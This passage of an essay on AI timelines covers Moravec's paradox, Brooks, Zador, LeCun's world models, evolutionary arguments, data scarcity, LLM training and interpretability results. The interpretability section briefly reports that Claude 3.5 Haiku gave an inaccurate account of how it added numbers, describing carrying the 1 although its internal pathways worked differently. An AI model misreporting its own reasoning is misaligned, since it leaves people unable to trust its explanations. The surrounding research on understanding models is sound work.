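On these figures, insects took about three billion years to appear, and expert reasoning developed in a tiny fraction of that time at the end. (Agriculture is closer to 12,000 years old, but this doesn't affect the argument.) Brooks inferred that language, problem solving and expert knowledge are fairly simple once a creature can move around in a changing environment and sense it well enough to survive and reproduce.

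He built his robots accordingly, in layers that each connected sensing directly to action. The lowest layer kept the robot from bumping into things, the next made it wander, and another made it head for distant places. The robot had no central model of the world. One robot, Herbert, roamed the laboratory's offices collecting empty soda cans.

The cognitive scientist David Kirsh replied in the same volume of the journal with *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?* (1991). He agreed that creatures can do a surprising amount without reasoning, as long as their perception is tuned to the right features of their surroundings. But he thought there was a limit to what a creature without concepts could do. If so, adding more layers to Herbert would never produce a mathematician, and the last few lines of the table may hide a different kind of difficulty.

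### Moravec's paradox

In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, observed that it is comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. Brooks's later argument would explain this pattern.

His explanation was also evolutionary. The sensory and motor parts of the brain encode a billion years of experience of the world. Reasoning is "the thinnest veneer of human thought", perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and it works only because this older and mostly unconscious knowledge supports it. People find reasoning hard because they haven't had time to get good at it. A later essay, *Ripples and Puddles* (Moravec, 2000), compares calculation to little ripples on a deep, turbulent pool. A person has to calm the pool before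 the ripples can form, but a computer can make them in a shallow pan.

A robot hand that OpenAI trained to solve a Rubik's cube illustrates the paradox. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) used an ordinary program to work out which faces to turn and a neural network to control the fingers. The network practised in simulation for the equivalent of about 13,000 years, but the hand succeeded in only 20% of its attempts at the hardest scrambles. Most failures happened because it dropped the cube or had trouble turning a face.

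The explanation and the metaphor lead to different forecasts. If reasoning works only when sensorimotor knowledge supports it, a machine needs an animal's skills before it can reason well. If the shallow-pan metaphor is right, a machine can reason without those skills. The difference matters a great deal for AI timelines because human-level general intelligence, as defined here, covers intellectual tasks. A machine that can't load a dishwasher could still qualify, unless the intellectual tasks depend on the same skills.

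### Animals first

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador thinks engineers should start with animal intelligence. In *A critique of pure learning*, Zador (2019) wrote that nobody could build a machine that could make a nest, stalk prey or load a dishwasher, and that AI was in many ways far from the intelligence of even a spider. But he expected progress beyond mouse-level intelligence to be quick, because human intelligence "may be only a small step away". The basic organisation of the neocortex is about 100 million years old, whereas modern humans are only a few hundred thousand years old, and there is no evidence that the human brain uses fundamental principles that a mouse's lacks.

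Zador also argued that animal skills are hard to reproduce by training because animals don't learn most of them. Spiders are born ready to hunt, and a colt can walk within hours. Deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig the kind of burrow their biological parents dig. Evolution has selected rules for wiring up the brain that provide much of this ability, and an engineer who trains a network from scratch has to make up for the lack of them.

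Three years later, Zador and 26 other researchers turned the idea into a research programme in *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (Zador, Escola and colleagues, 2022). They proposed an "embodied Turing test" for artificial animals, which could be robots or simulations. An artificial animal passes if nobody can tell its behaviour from the living animal's. An artificial beaver would have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel would have to jump through trees. The researchers suggested starting with worms and flies, then working through fish and rodents to primates. They expected the step from primates to human-level intelligence to be "considerably smaller" than the work before it.

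Like the worm argument, this assumes that simple animals come first. However, the test requires a simulation, not an emulation, so a machine could pass it without revealing much about the animal, as the digital sphinx suggests. The test is also stricter than necessary for most engineering, because a machine would fail it by building excellent dams in a way no beaver would.

### LeCun's cats and dogs

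Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, co-wrote the NeuroAI paper and has become the best-known advocate of the view. He left Meta to found AMI Labs, which raised about $1 billion to pursue this approach. In *EP20* (2025) of the podcast The Information Bottleneck, he argued that the hardest problem in AI is reaching the level of a dog. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) quotes him as saying in April that current systems are "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world." In July he told a Paris conference that machines could not do what a 10-year-old can, "or even what a cat can do", according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*.

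His argument is about prediction. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text. It can't know which piece will come, but it has a fixed list of perhaps 100,000 candidates and can give each a probability. Video offers no such list. Even a tiny grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, has

$$256^{10{,}000} \approx 10^{24{,}082}$$

possible versions, and most of the differences between them are details that nobody could predict or would care about. LeCun therefore wants a system that first learns a summary of the scene, $s_t$, which leaves out the unpredictable details, and then learns a rule

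$$s_{t+1} \approx f(s_t, a_t)$$

for how an action $a_t$ will change it. He calls this a world model. In LeCun and Manyika (2026), in *Learning Abstractions*, he explains that a machine with such a model could plan by searching for actions that lead to a desired state, as people do in situations they have never met before. A pure language model, he says, has no such search.

LeCun told his audience at Brown that within five years researchers might, at the very best, be convinced that they were on a good path to human intelligence. One of his reasons was that AI had "always been much harder than we thought" for 70 years. But he also said he had worked on predicting video for at least ten years, hoping it would teach machines how the world works, and was surprised when a simple form of prediction worked so well for text. So leading researchers have sometimes overestimated difficulty too, in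 this case the difficulty of language, which most people would have considered far harder than anything a cat does.

### Reasoning first

*Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) starts from much the same premise as Zador but makes the opposite forecast. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at the forecasting organisation Epoch AI, expected AI to automate the abstract parts of mathematics and science, software engineering, novel writing and much of management before the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons.

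He reached this conclusion by revising Moravec's explanation. In his version, a skill is hard to reproduce when it is old and has been under strong selection pressure to keep improving. Age alone isn't enough, since basic communication is old and computers are far better at it than people, at least in the amount of information they can exchange. Sight and movement meet both conditions, but mathematical research meets neither, so people are rather bad at it and their performance is easier for a machine to beat.

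Erdil adds that we can tell the two kinds of skill apart by how much people vary in them, without knowing how the skills evolved. When evolution has selected strongly for a skill, nearly everyone is about equally good at it, as with walking. The best mathematicians, by contrast, may be ten times as productive as typical ones. We tend to call a task hard when a few people are much better at it than the rest, so tasks like walking look easy. On this view, a large gap between the best people and the median suggests that AI will do the task relatively early.

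Progress since then has favoured Erdil's order. AI systems are now proving famous theorems, yet in July 2026 LeCun could still compare them unfavourably with a house cat. The step from mouse to human may be as small as Zador thought, but engineers built systems with many human abilities without first reproducing those of a mouse. Part of his view could still be right, because people with bodies wrote the text that language models learn from, and the models may have indirectly picked up some of the older knowledge that humans share with other animals.

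### Is evolutionary time a measure of difficulty?

Brooks, Moravec and Zador all infer how hard an ability is from how long evolution took to produce it. Brooks's own table weakens this inference, because nervous systems are less than a billion years old and so did not exist for at least 2.5 billion of his 3.5 billion years. During that time evolution produced cells, photosynthesis and other chemistry, which a roboticist doesn't need to reproduce because a robot can run on a battery.

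The comparison depends heavily on the starting date, and it looks quite different with a later one. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) dates the last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system, to at least 560 million years ago. Using that date and Brooks's date for insects, evolution took about 110 million years to get from such a worm to an insect, and another 450 million to reach people. The longer second period doesn't prove that people were the harder problem.

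Natural selection also doesn't consistently favor intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a better brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature, and that learning benefits animals less if they will probably die young. Much of natural selection acts on traits unrelated to intelligence, such as resistance to parasites. An ability can therefore appear late because few animals would have benefited from it earlier, even if it was easy to evolve. This is as much a problem for Brooks's argument as for the argument that the late arrival of humans proves human intelligence is hard.

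A less obvious problem is that only intelligent life can ask how hard intelligence was to evolve. Even if it evolves on only one in $10^{1000}$ planets with life, everyone who asks will live on one of those planets and find that evolution produced it in the time available. Shulman and Bostrom call this an observation selection effect, and it also distorts the observed timing of the individual steps.

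They borrow an illustration from the economist Robin Hanson. Someone has an hour to pick five locks by trial and error, one after another. The three hardest would normally take 1, 10 and 100 hours, and we hear only about attempts that succeed. In a successful attempt, the three longest times might be 15, 17 and 19 minutes, and nothing about them reveals which lock was which. The reason is fairly simple. Let step $i$ have a constant chance $\lambda_i$ per hour of being completed once the previous step is done, and let all $n$ steps normally take much longer than the available time $T$. The probability density for completing them at times $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_n < T$ is

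$$\prod_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i e^{-\lambda_i (t_i - t_{i-1})} \approx \lambda_1 \lambda_2 \cdots \lambda_n,$$

with $t_0 = 0$, because every exponent is close to zero. The right-hand side doesn't depend on the times. Among successful attempts, all sequences of times are therefore about equally likely, and every step takes $T/(n+1)$ on average, however hard it was. With three hard locks and an hour, that is 15 minutes each.

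So if the origin of nervous systems and the origin of human reasoning were both very improbable, we couldn't tell from their durations which was harder. The time a step takes does reflect its difficulty when the step is easy. The model also gives Zador some support, because a short period is unlikely to contain many hard steps. Shulman and Bostrom conclude with high confidence that at most one has occurred in the 6 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. But one could be enough to make the last step very large.

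Abilities that evolved more than once are better evidence, because observers could exist on a planet where each ability evolved only once. Octopuses and crows both evolved memory, complex learning and tool use separately from our own ancestors, so those abilities were probably not extremely hard to evolve once a primitive nervous system existed. There is no comparable evidence that the step from crow-level to human-level intelligence was easy. Humans may have occupied the niche first and prevented a second case, but the biological record gives more support to the view that animal cognition is easy than to the view that human reasoning is.

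How much weight this evidence deserves depends on whether your own existence is evidence for theories on which many observers exist, an unsettled question in probability. Some philosophers think it is. If they are right, intelligence almost certainly wasn't extremely hard to evolve, whatever the fossils show. Otherwise, we have to rely on clues like the octopus's intelligence. On either view, engineers could find a cat's abilities harder or easier to build than a mathematician's, because their tools and materials are very different from evolution's.

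### What robots and driverless cars can do

LeCun's "completely helpless" is too strong a description of walking robots. In *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (2022), Miki, Lee and colleagues trained a controller for a four-legged robot by trial and error in simulation, then took the robot hiking on a Swiss mountain. It climbed 120 metres in 31 minutes, four minutes faster than the time given for human walkers.

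Robots with hands are behind, though they have improved. In November 2025 the company Physical Intelligence reported that a robot running its model $\pi^{*}_{0.6}$ had made espresso drinks for 13 hours and that another had folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two. The model had trained for these jobs, learning from human demonstrations, corrections, and its own practice, which roughly halved its failure rate on some of the hardest tasks. The BEHAVIOR Challenge, a broader test the same year, set 50 long household tasks in a simulated home. The winning entry, described in *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (Larchenko, Zarin and Karnatak, 2025), scored 26% on a measure that gives partial credit for unfinished tasks.

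Driving is the animal-like skill that machines now perform most widely. It requires seeing, judging distances and anticipating what other road users will do. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that Waymo's driverless cars give more than half a million rides a week. Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. But in November, California barred the cars from freeways after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around police cars holding back traffic.

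The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports that LeCun said in July that there are no Level 5 cars. His remark is compatible with all this. Level 5 means driving anywhere a person could, in any conditions, and Waymo restricts its cars to places and conditions it has approved. Getting this far has taken the company more than 15 years of testing on public roads. A cat in an unfamiliar building does something the cars can't, but engineers got the cars to do something useful and rather difficult without first explaining how any animal finds its way around.

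### Scarce data as a rival explanation

A more ordinary reason why chatbots arrived before household robots may be that they had far more data to learn from. People have put an enormous amount of text on the internet, but hardly anyone records the forces in their fingers while washing dishes. The roboticist Ken Goldberg (2025), in *Good old-fashioned engineering can close the 100,000-year "data gap" in robotics*, estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model. No collection of robot movements is close to that size. Erdil accepts data as a second factor alongside evolution, since a machine can make up for a worse learning method by seeing far more examples than a person could.

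Comparing walking with handling objects gives a rough test of the two explanations. Animals have walked for hundreds of millions of years, while skilled hands evolved much later, mostly in primates. If older skills were harder for robots, walking should be the harder of the two, yet robots walk well and handle objects badly. The data explanation fits better, because engineers can simulate feet on the ground quickly and accurately enough to generate as much practice as they like, whereas cloth, food and cluttered drawers are much harder to simulate. More practice isn't always enough, though, since the Rubik's cube hand was still unreliable after 13,000 simulated years. Erdil could also reply that hands have been under intense selection, though for less time, but then the evolutionary explanation would fit almost any result.

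LeCun rejects the idea that data is the constraint. He often compares the public text on the internet, about $10^{14}$ bytes, with what a young child sees. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and he estimates that the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes per second:

$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times (2 \times 10^6) \approx 1.2 \times 10^{14} \text{ bytes.}$$

Video is plentiful, so LeCun thinks what's missing is a method that can learn from it. His company's models can already flag physically impossible events in videos. But a video of someone opening a jar doesn't record how hard they gripped it, and a child can also try opening one. LeCun's world model needs data on which action was taken, so he may still need much more data from robots than his comparison suggests.

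If scarce data is most of the problem, the size of the current gap between chatbots and robots is a poor guide to how long it will last. Progress would speed up if someone found a cheap way to collect or simulate the missing data, much as research on the worm did once experimenters could stimulate its neurons one by one.

### A paradox nobody tested

There may also be no general pattern to explain. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, a January 2026 essay in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that nobody has tested the paradox on a fair sample of tasks. AI researchers talk about tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines, like playing soccer, and tasks that are hard for people and easy for machines, like searching the web. They rarely mention tasks that are easy for both, such as tic-tac-toe, or hard for both, such as predicting stock prices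 or reading an undeciphered script.

Leaving those out is enough to create the paradox. If there are 100 tasks of each of the four kinds, half of the tasks that are easy for people are easy for machines, and so are half of those that are hard for people, so the correlation between difficulty for people and difficulty for machines is 0. If researchers discuss only the soccer and web-search groups, every task that is easy for people is hard for machines and vice versa, so the correlation becomes −1.

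Nobody knows the real proportions, and there is no obvious way to count tasks. But the criticism is serious, and computer vision supports it. Researchers cited vision as a standard example of the paradox until around 2012, when machines suddenly became much better at recognising objects. Narayanan thinks the same could happen in robotics at any time. He is less convincing on reasoning. He wrote that AI able to replace human experts in open-ended fields such as scientific research was "still very much unsolved". Some later results in mathematics fit his suggestion that machines reason best where they can check their answers, but they came much sooner than one would expect from his tone.

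Erdil's rule about the gap between the best people and the rest would be easier to test than the paradox, because one could measure the gap before anyone automates the task. Narayanan's examples show where the rule might fail. Record companies claim that a few people are far better than most at picking hit songs, but it isn't clear that this will be easy to automate.

Most of the worm's skills, like playing tic-tac-toe, are easy to build into a machine. A simple wheeled robot can steer towards a smell, back away from a poke and return to temperatures at which it previously found food, so Moravec's paradox gives no reason to think these abilities are hard to build.

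## Large language models: built without being understood

An engineer can build a robot that follows a smell because the rule is easy to write down. Nobody can write down the rules for holding a conversation, yet chatbots can hold one. Their makers wrote a procedure that adjusts a network until it produces suitable text, and they still can't explain most of what the network does. Chatbots are therefore a good test of premise 3 of the worm argument, that building human-level AI requires understanding human intelligence.

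### How training replaces design

A language model is a neural network, which is a very long formula containing billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The words and pieces of words that it learns to predict are called tokens. The neuroscientist Christof Koch calls this prediction "a seemingly idiotic task" in Scientific American's *Will Machines Ever Become Conscious?*

Let $x_1, \dots, x_T$ be the tokens of a passage, $\theta$ all the weights, and $p_\theta$ the probabilities the network gives to possible next tokens. The training program measures the network's error by the loss

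$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

If the network gave the correct token a probability of 0.9, that token adds about 0.1 to the sum. If it gave it 0.1, the token adds 2.3. The program then calculates how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla_\theta L(\theta).$$

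The gradient $\nabla_\theta L$ is the list of those slopes, one for each weight, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step.

Suppose a model knows only three words and has to continue "The cat sat on the". It gives "mat" a probability of 0.2, "floor" 0.5 and "moon" 0.3, and the correct next word is "mat". The model computes these probabilities from internal scores, one for each word. The slope of the loss for each score is the word's probability, minus 1 if the word is correct, so the slopes here are −0.8, 0.5 and 0.3. If we apply one step with $\eta = 1$ directly to the scores, the score for "mat" rises by 0.8, the other two fall by 0.5 and 0.3, and the probability of "mat" goes from 0.20 to 0.46. In a real model the scores depend on billions of weights, so the program uses backpropagation to carry the slopes back through the network layer by layer, and then adjusts the weights.

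Nothing in these formulas refers to grammar, geography or arithmetic. But a network that has learned some grammar predicts text better than one that hasn't, so the updates favour weights that encode grammar, in whatever form training happens to produce.

Developers then train the model to follow instructions, and in recent years they have added a great deal of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The model makes several attempts $y$ at a problem $q$, and a program gives each attempt a reward $r$ of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. In a simple version, each attempt changes the weights by

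$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \, (r - \bar{r}) \, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid q),$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the average reward. If two of eight attempts succeed, $\bar{r}$ is 0.25. The successful attempts then become more likely, with a factor of 0.75, and the failures less likely, with a factor of 0.25. The developers need a way to check answers, but they don't need to know how to find them.

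The Chinese company DeepSeek published an unusually pure example in January 2025. Its researchers took a model that had only learned to predict text and rewarded it for correct final answers and for using a set format. The model's accuracy on problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%. It also began writing longer solutions, checking its steps and trying other approaches. The researchers hadn't programmed any of this, though the text the model had learned from contained many examples of people checking their work.

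### What the builders had to understand

The builders still had to understand a lot. They needed an objective that a computer can calculate, a way to find its gradient, a network design that runs efficiently on many chips, and large amounts of reasonably clean text. They also had to know how to divide a budget between a bigger network and more data.

Engineers built large language models with little neuroscience, starting from a description of the neuron that biologists reject. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* traces neural networks back to 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described the neuron as a switch that is either on or off. The science historian Matthew Cobb calls that framework "complete rubbish" as an account of nervous systems. Backpropagation didn't come directly from neuroscience either, but image-recognition networks do use a simplified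 version of what Hubel and Wiesel found in the visual cortex of cats.

Much of what the builders knew let them predict results without explaining them. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models and fitted the formula

$$L = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}},$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of training tokens. For 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens it gives a loss of about 1.94. This is very useful to someone about to spend millions of dollars on training. It doesn't explain why the exponents have these values, and it can't tell a developer at what loss a model will start to do long division.

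Nearly all current language models use a network design called the transformer, and some of that design came from trial and error. In 2020, Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, compared several versions of one component and found that a few worked better than the standard one. He offered no explanation, writing that "we attribute their success, as all else, to divine benevolence."

None of this knowledge is about how people reason or use language, which is what Allen and Greaves thought programmers would need, though one could say it amounts to understanding intelligence, or at least learning. The builders could do without knowing how people reason partly because they had trillions of words in which people had recorded the results of their thinking, and worm modellers had no such record. A model trained on those words learns to imitate what human intelligence produces without any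 access to the mechanism behind it.

### Complete data and partial explanations

Language models are much easier to experiment on than the worm. Anyone with a model's files can read every weight exactly and record the activity of every unit. They can also switch off one unit, run the same input again, and repeat this as often as they like on identical copies. Worm biologists needed seven years to do something similar for about a quarter of the worm's neuron pairs.

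Quanta Magazine describes both neural networks and brains as close to "black boxes". Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained network produces its outputs, and its most complete successes have been with very small networks.

The best-known example is in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* by Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023). They trained a small transformer with more than 200,000 weights to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours, so that 100 + 50 gives 37. After training on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums, it got almost all the others right too.

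The network turned out to be doing trigonometry. It represents a number $n$ by the angles $2\pi k n/113$ for five different values of $k$, as if each number were a position on five dials that turn at different speeds. It combines the angles for the two inputs $a$ and $b$ using identities such as $\cos(u+v) = \cos u \cos v - \sin u \sin v$. It then gives each possible answer $c$ a score of roughly

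$$\sum_{k} \alpha_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k (a+b-c)}{113}\right),$$

where the $\alpha_k$ are positive constants. For $a = 100$, $b = 50$ and $c = 37$, the bracket $a + b - c$ is 113, so every angle is a whole number of turns and every cosine is 1. Any other answer makes all five cosines smaller. With a single dial some wrong answers would score almost as well, but the five dials rarely come close together. To test the explanation, the researchers removed parts of the output. Removing any of the five frequencies made the network worse, while removing everything else made it better.

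This is as good an explanation as anyone has of a trained network, and it took experts a lot of work to explain how the network does something a programmer can write in one line. The explanation also doesn't apply to every network that does the same sums. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong and colleagues (2023) found that networks with slightly different designs sometimes learn a different algorithm for the same task, much as lobsters with different synapses produce the same rhythm.

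Explanations of commercial models are far less complete. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic built a partial substitute for a language model from units that respond to recognisable things such as a country or a rhyme. In tests on a small 18-layer model, the best substitute produced the same next token as the original about half the time.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model then in public use, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. When Haiku adds 36 and 59, one pathway estimates the rough size of the answer while another works out that it must end in 5. But when asked how it got 95, Haiku described carrying the 1, the method taught in school. When it writes a rhyming couplet, it chooses a candidate for the final word before starting the second line. The method gave the researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts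 they tried, and even then it captured only a small part of what the model was doing. Nobody has a good estimate of how much of a model's whole behaviour such work explains, but it must be much less than a quarter.

Researchers can also train networks to be easier to explain. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI forced nearly all of a network's weights to be zero. The circuits for simple tasks, such as closing a quotation in computer code with the right kind of mark, were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary networks with the same loss. The team could explain a few of these circuits from start to finish. But such networks take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of similar ability, so no company is likely to build a leading chatbot this way soon.

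By the end of 2025 Neel Nanda, who had led the work on clock addition, was running an interpretability team at Google DeepMind. He and his colleagues announced that they would stop treating complete reverse-engineering as their main goal and would instead look for partial explanations that help with particular safety problems.

Anyone with complete data on a language model can copy it and reproduce its outputs, but those data haven't been enough to explain how it works. Biologists with equally good data on the worm could probably build a working copy, but they might still be unable to say how it works. Missing measurements are therefore a good explanation of why nobody has built a working copy of the worm, but a weaker one of why nobody can fully explain it.

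The worm could still be easier to explain than a chatbot, because it has only a few thousand connections. Researchers explained the addition network, which has many more weights than that, but they knew exactly what it was for, it did only one thing, and its units are much simpler than living cells. According to Quanta Magazine, an artificial network needs five to eight layers to match the complexity of a single biological neuron.

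### What the models can do in late 2026

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's tasks, which are mostly about software, horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

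The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyses METR's data with more realistic uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put a 27-hour horizon anywhere between about 12 and 62 hours.

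Multiplying task length by ten doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to show that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult than 2-minute ones. Extending the length of tasks that models could do from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This is a reason to be less impressed by the early part of the trend, but not by progress since models passed 30 minutes.

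The most striking results have been in mathematics. Williams recounts that in May 2026 OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved a fairly well-known Paul Erdős conjecture about distances between points. In September the company solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a million-dollar prize problem about the equations of fluid flow. In October it released 706 significant results at once. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November, though the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

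Claude had help proving the hypothesis. According to MoveTheNeedle.news, Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Claude's contribution was still well beyond anything Chomsky or Allen had seen AI do when they wrote about it.

Models do worse on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. METR also asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In a separate evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's strongest models, METR (2026) found a substantial improvement on checkable tasks but thought the model probably couldn't fully automate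 AI research. This is roughly what one would expect from reinforcement learning, which needs a reward that a program can calculate.

Results from real workplaces are mixed. OpenAI published figures on its own researchers' use of AI agents in *Research acceleration* (2026). As Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports, the agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without help but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the part of the business that runs finished models. Epoch AI gave six models, including the two that lead its index of capabilities, some of its own staff's work. None of them met the standard it sets for employees, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

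*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares data from inside OpenAI and Google with time horizons estimated from the same models' benchmark scores. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The estimates are not METR's own measurements, and one objection Naam discusses is that some tasks may have been impossible. Even so, a gap that large is hard to dismiss. Office work often lacks the clear instructions and complete materials that come with a benchmark task.

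Current models still fall short of doing nearly every intellectual task that people can do. But they do enough of them, including some that only a few people in the world could attempt, to show that builders can make a lot of progress without knowing how the models' abilities work.

### Koch and Tononi's robbery picture

In 2008 Koch and Tononi proposed a task for machines that they thought would require consciousness. They printed a still from the film *Repo Man* in which one man points a gun at another, who has his hands up in front of shelves of bottles. A machine should be able to identify this as a robbery, probably in a liquor store, and explain that the second man has raised his hands because of the gun. It should also identify what is missing, such as a getaway car. To pass, it would have to describe any picture so well that a judge couldn't distinguish its description from a person's.

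"No machine or program comes close," they wrote. They expected that programs would very soon be able to label objects such as people and guns, but thought a program wouldn't conclude "robbery" unless someone had explicitly written a rule for it. Even then, the program might raise a false alarm over a five-year-old with a toy pistol.

Developers trained networks on pictures and text, and the networks learned to describe scenes as well as list what was in them, without anyone writing a rule for it. When OpenAI introduced GPT-4 in 2023, one of its examples was a photograph of a man ironing clothes on a board attached to a taxi. The model correctly identified what was unusual about it. It is now ordinary to ask a chatbot to describe a film still of a robbery, including who is threatening whom. The still from *Repo Man* has become a poor test because its description has been in print since 2008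 and may be in the training data.

The full test is much harder, since it covers every possible scene. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo and colleagues (2025) showed leading models pictures of familiar things that had been altered, such as an animal with an extra leg or a sports logo with an extra stripe. The models counted correctly only about 17% of the time, usually giving the number for the normal version. Although the models of 2025 did most of what "no machine" could do in 2008, they would have failed the test as Koch and Tononi stated it, because an adult who looked carefully would count correctly.

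None of this shows that the models are conscious, but the worm argument depends only on what they can do. The test relied on Tononi's integrated information theory, which holds that a system is conscious to the extent that its parts form a single whole with a large repertoire of states. Koch and Tononi thought that a machine able to tell any scene from all others would need such a repertoire. But Koch now writes in Scientific American that, on the same theory, two networks can respond identically to every input while only one of them feels anything. If so, no test of picture descriptions could show whether a machine is conscious. The theory also implies that ordinary digital computers have almost no consciousness, whatever software they run. Rival theories that tie consciousness to what a system does leave more room for conscious machines.

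Koch now writes differently about that ability. His article first appeared in December 2019, and a later revision discusses chatbots such as OpenAI's o1. In it he says AI has "eclipsed glacial advances in neurotechnology", and he isn't surprised, because bits are much easier to manipulate than atoms inside a head. When critics object that AI still can't do something, he suggests waiting a few months. His pessimism in 2008 was about copying brains, and slow progress on the worm has largely supported it. He now thinks most experts expect general AI soon anyway, so he accepts premise 1 without drawing the conclusion.

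### Success that isn't a theory

Chomsky judges a program by whether it gives insight, and the interpretability results show how little insight a successful model gives by default. He and two co-authors raised a more testable objection in a 2023 *New York Times* essay. They argued that language models can learn humanly possible and humanly impossible languages equally easily, so their success is not evidence about the human capacity for language.

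Kallini and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Mission: Impossible Language Models* by training small models on English and on altered versions of it, some with scrambled word order and others with rules that depend on counting words. The models learned ordinary English more efficiently than the altered languages. This is evidence against the complaint, at least for small models and these kinds of altered languages, but it doesn't make the models a theory of language.

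The lack of a theory does make AI progress harder to forecast. A good theory of how models reason would let forecasters work out in advance which tasks the next model will fail at. For now, they have to extrapolate from tests, and the results can surprise them in either direction, as with the Riemann hypothesis and Epoch AI's office work. This is a reason to forecast a wider range of dates for human-level AI, but not to forecast later dates.

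Cobb goes further than Chomsky. He told Quanta Magazine that the algorithms "do not understand anything", and that even maggots have a kind of knowledge of their surroundings that computers lack. If he means that maggots learn by living in the world and computers mostly don't, he has a point. But a machine can prove theorems without this kind of understanding, and we can't infer from the lack of it what the machine will be unable to do.

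### Are language models the wrong kind of system?

Byrnes, who argued that building AI is easier than understanding the brain, thinks that language models will never become general intelligence. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he gives an example of something they can't do: write a business plan, found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in annual revenue without human help. Very few individuals could do that either, but groups of people regularly do, and Byrnes includes groups of AIs in the comparison.

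He thinks language models lack a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" and that developers compensate for its absence with huge amounts of computation and engineering. His evidence is again the learning system he sees in the human cortex, which has about 100 million repeating units. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories of how those units work. He argues that if any were correct and complete, somebody could turn it into a program that does what the cortex does. The essay doesn't argue for his claim that language models will fall short, and he accepts that he could be wrong.

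Byrnes illustrated how a simple idea could stay hidden for so long with the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody had proved despite the prize, but which might have had an elegant proof all along. Claude, a language model, has since helped to prove it, though not elegantly. If Claude lacks the simple core Byrnes described, then a system without that core can do things that most people would have expected to require it. This doesn't refute Byrnes, since he was talking about a different kind of task.

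LeCun's objection that a pure language model can't search for a plan is now somewhat weaker, for a similar reason. Models trained with reinforcement learning write out possible approaches, abandon those that fail and try others, and agents can run a program to see what happens. This is at least a crude kind of search. It works best where a computer can check the result, so LeCun can still argue that it doesn't help much with physical tasks such as cooking.

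The critics' view was common when they formed it. In a survey for a 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of respondents thought scaling up existing methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence. Critics most often cite two weaknesses in how the models learn.

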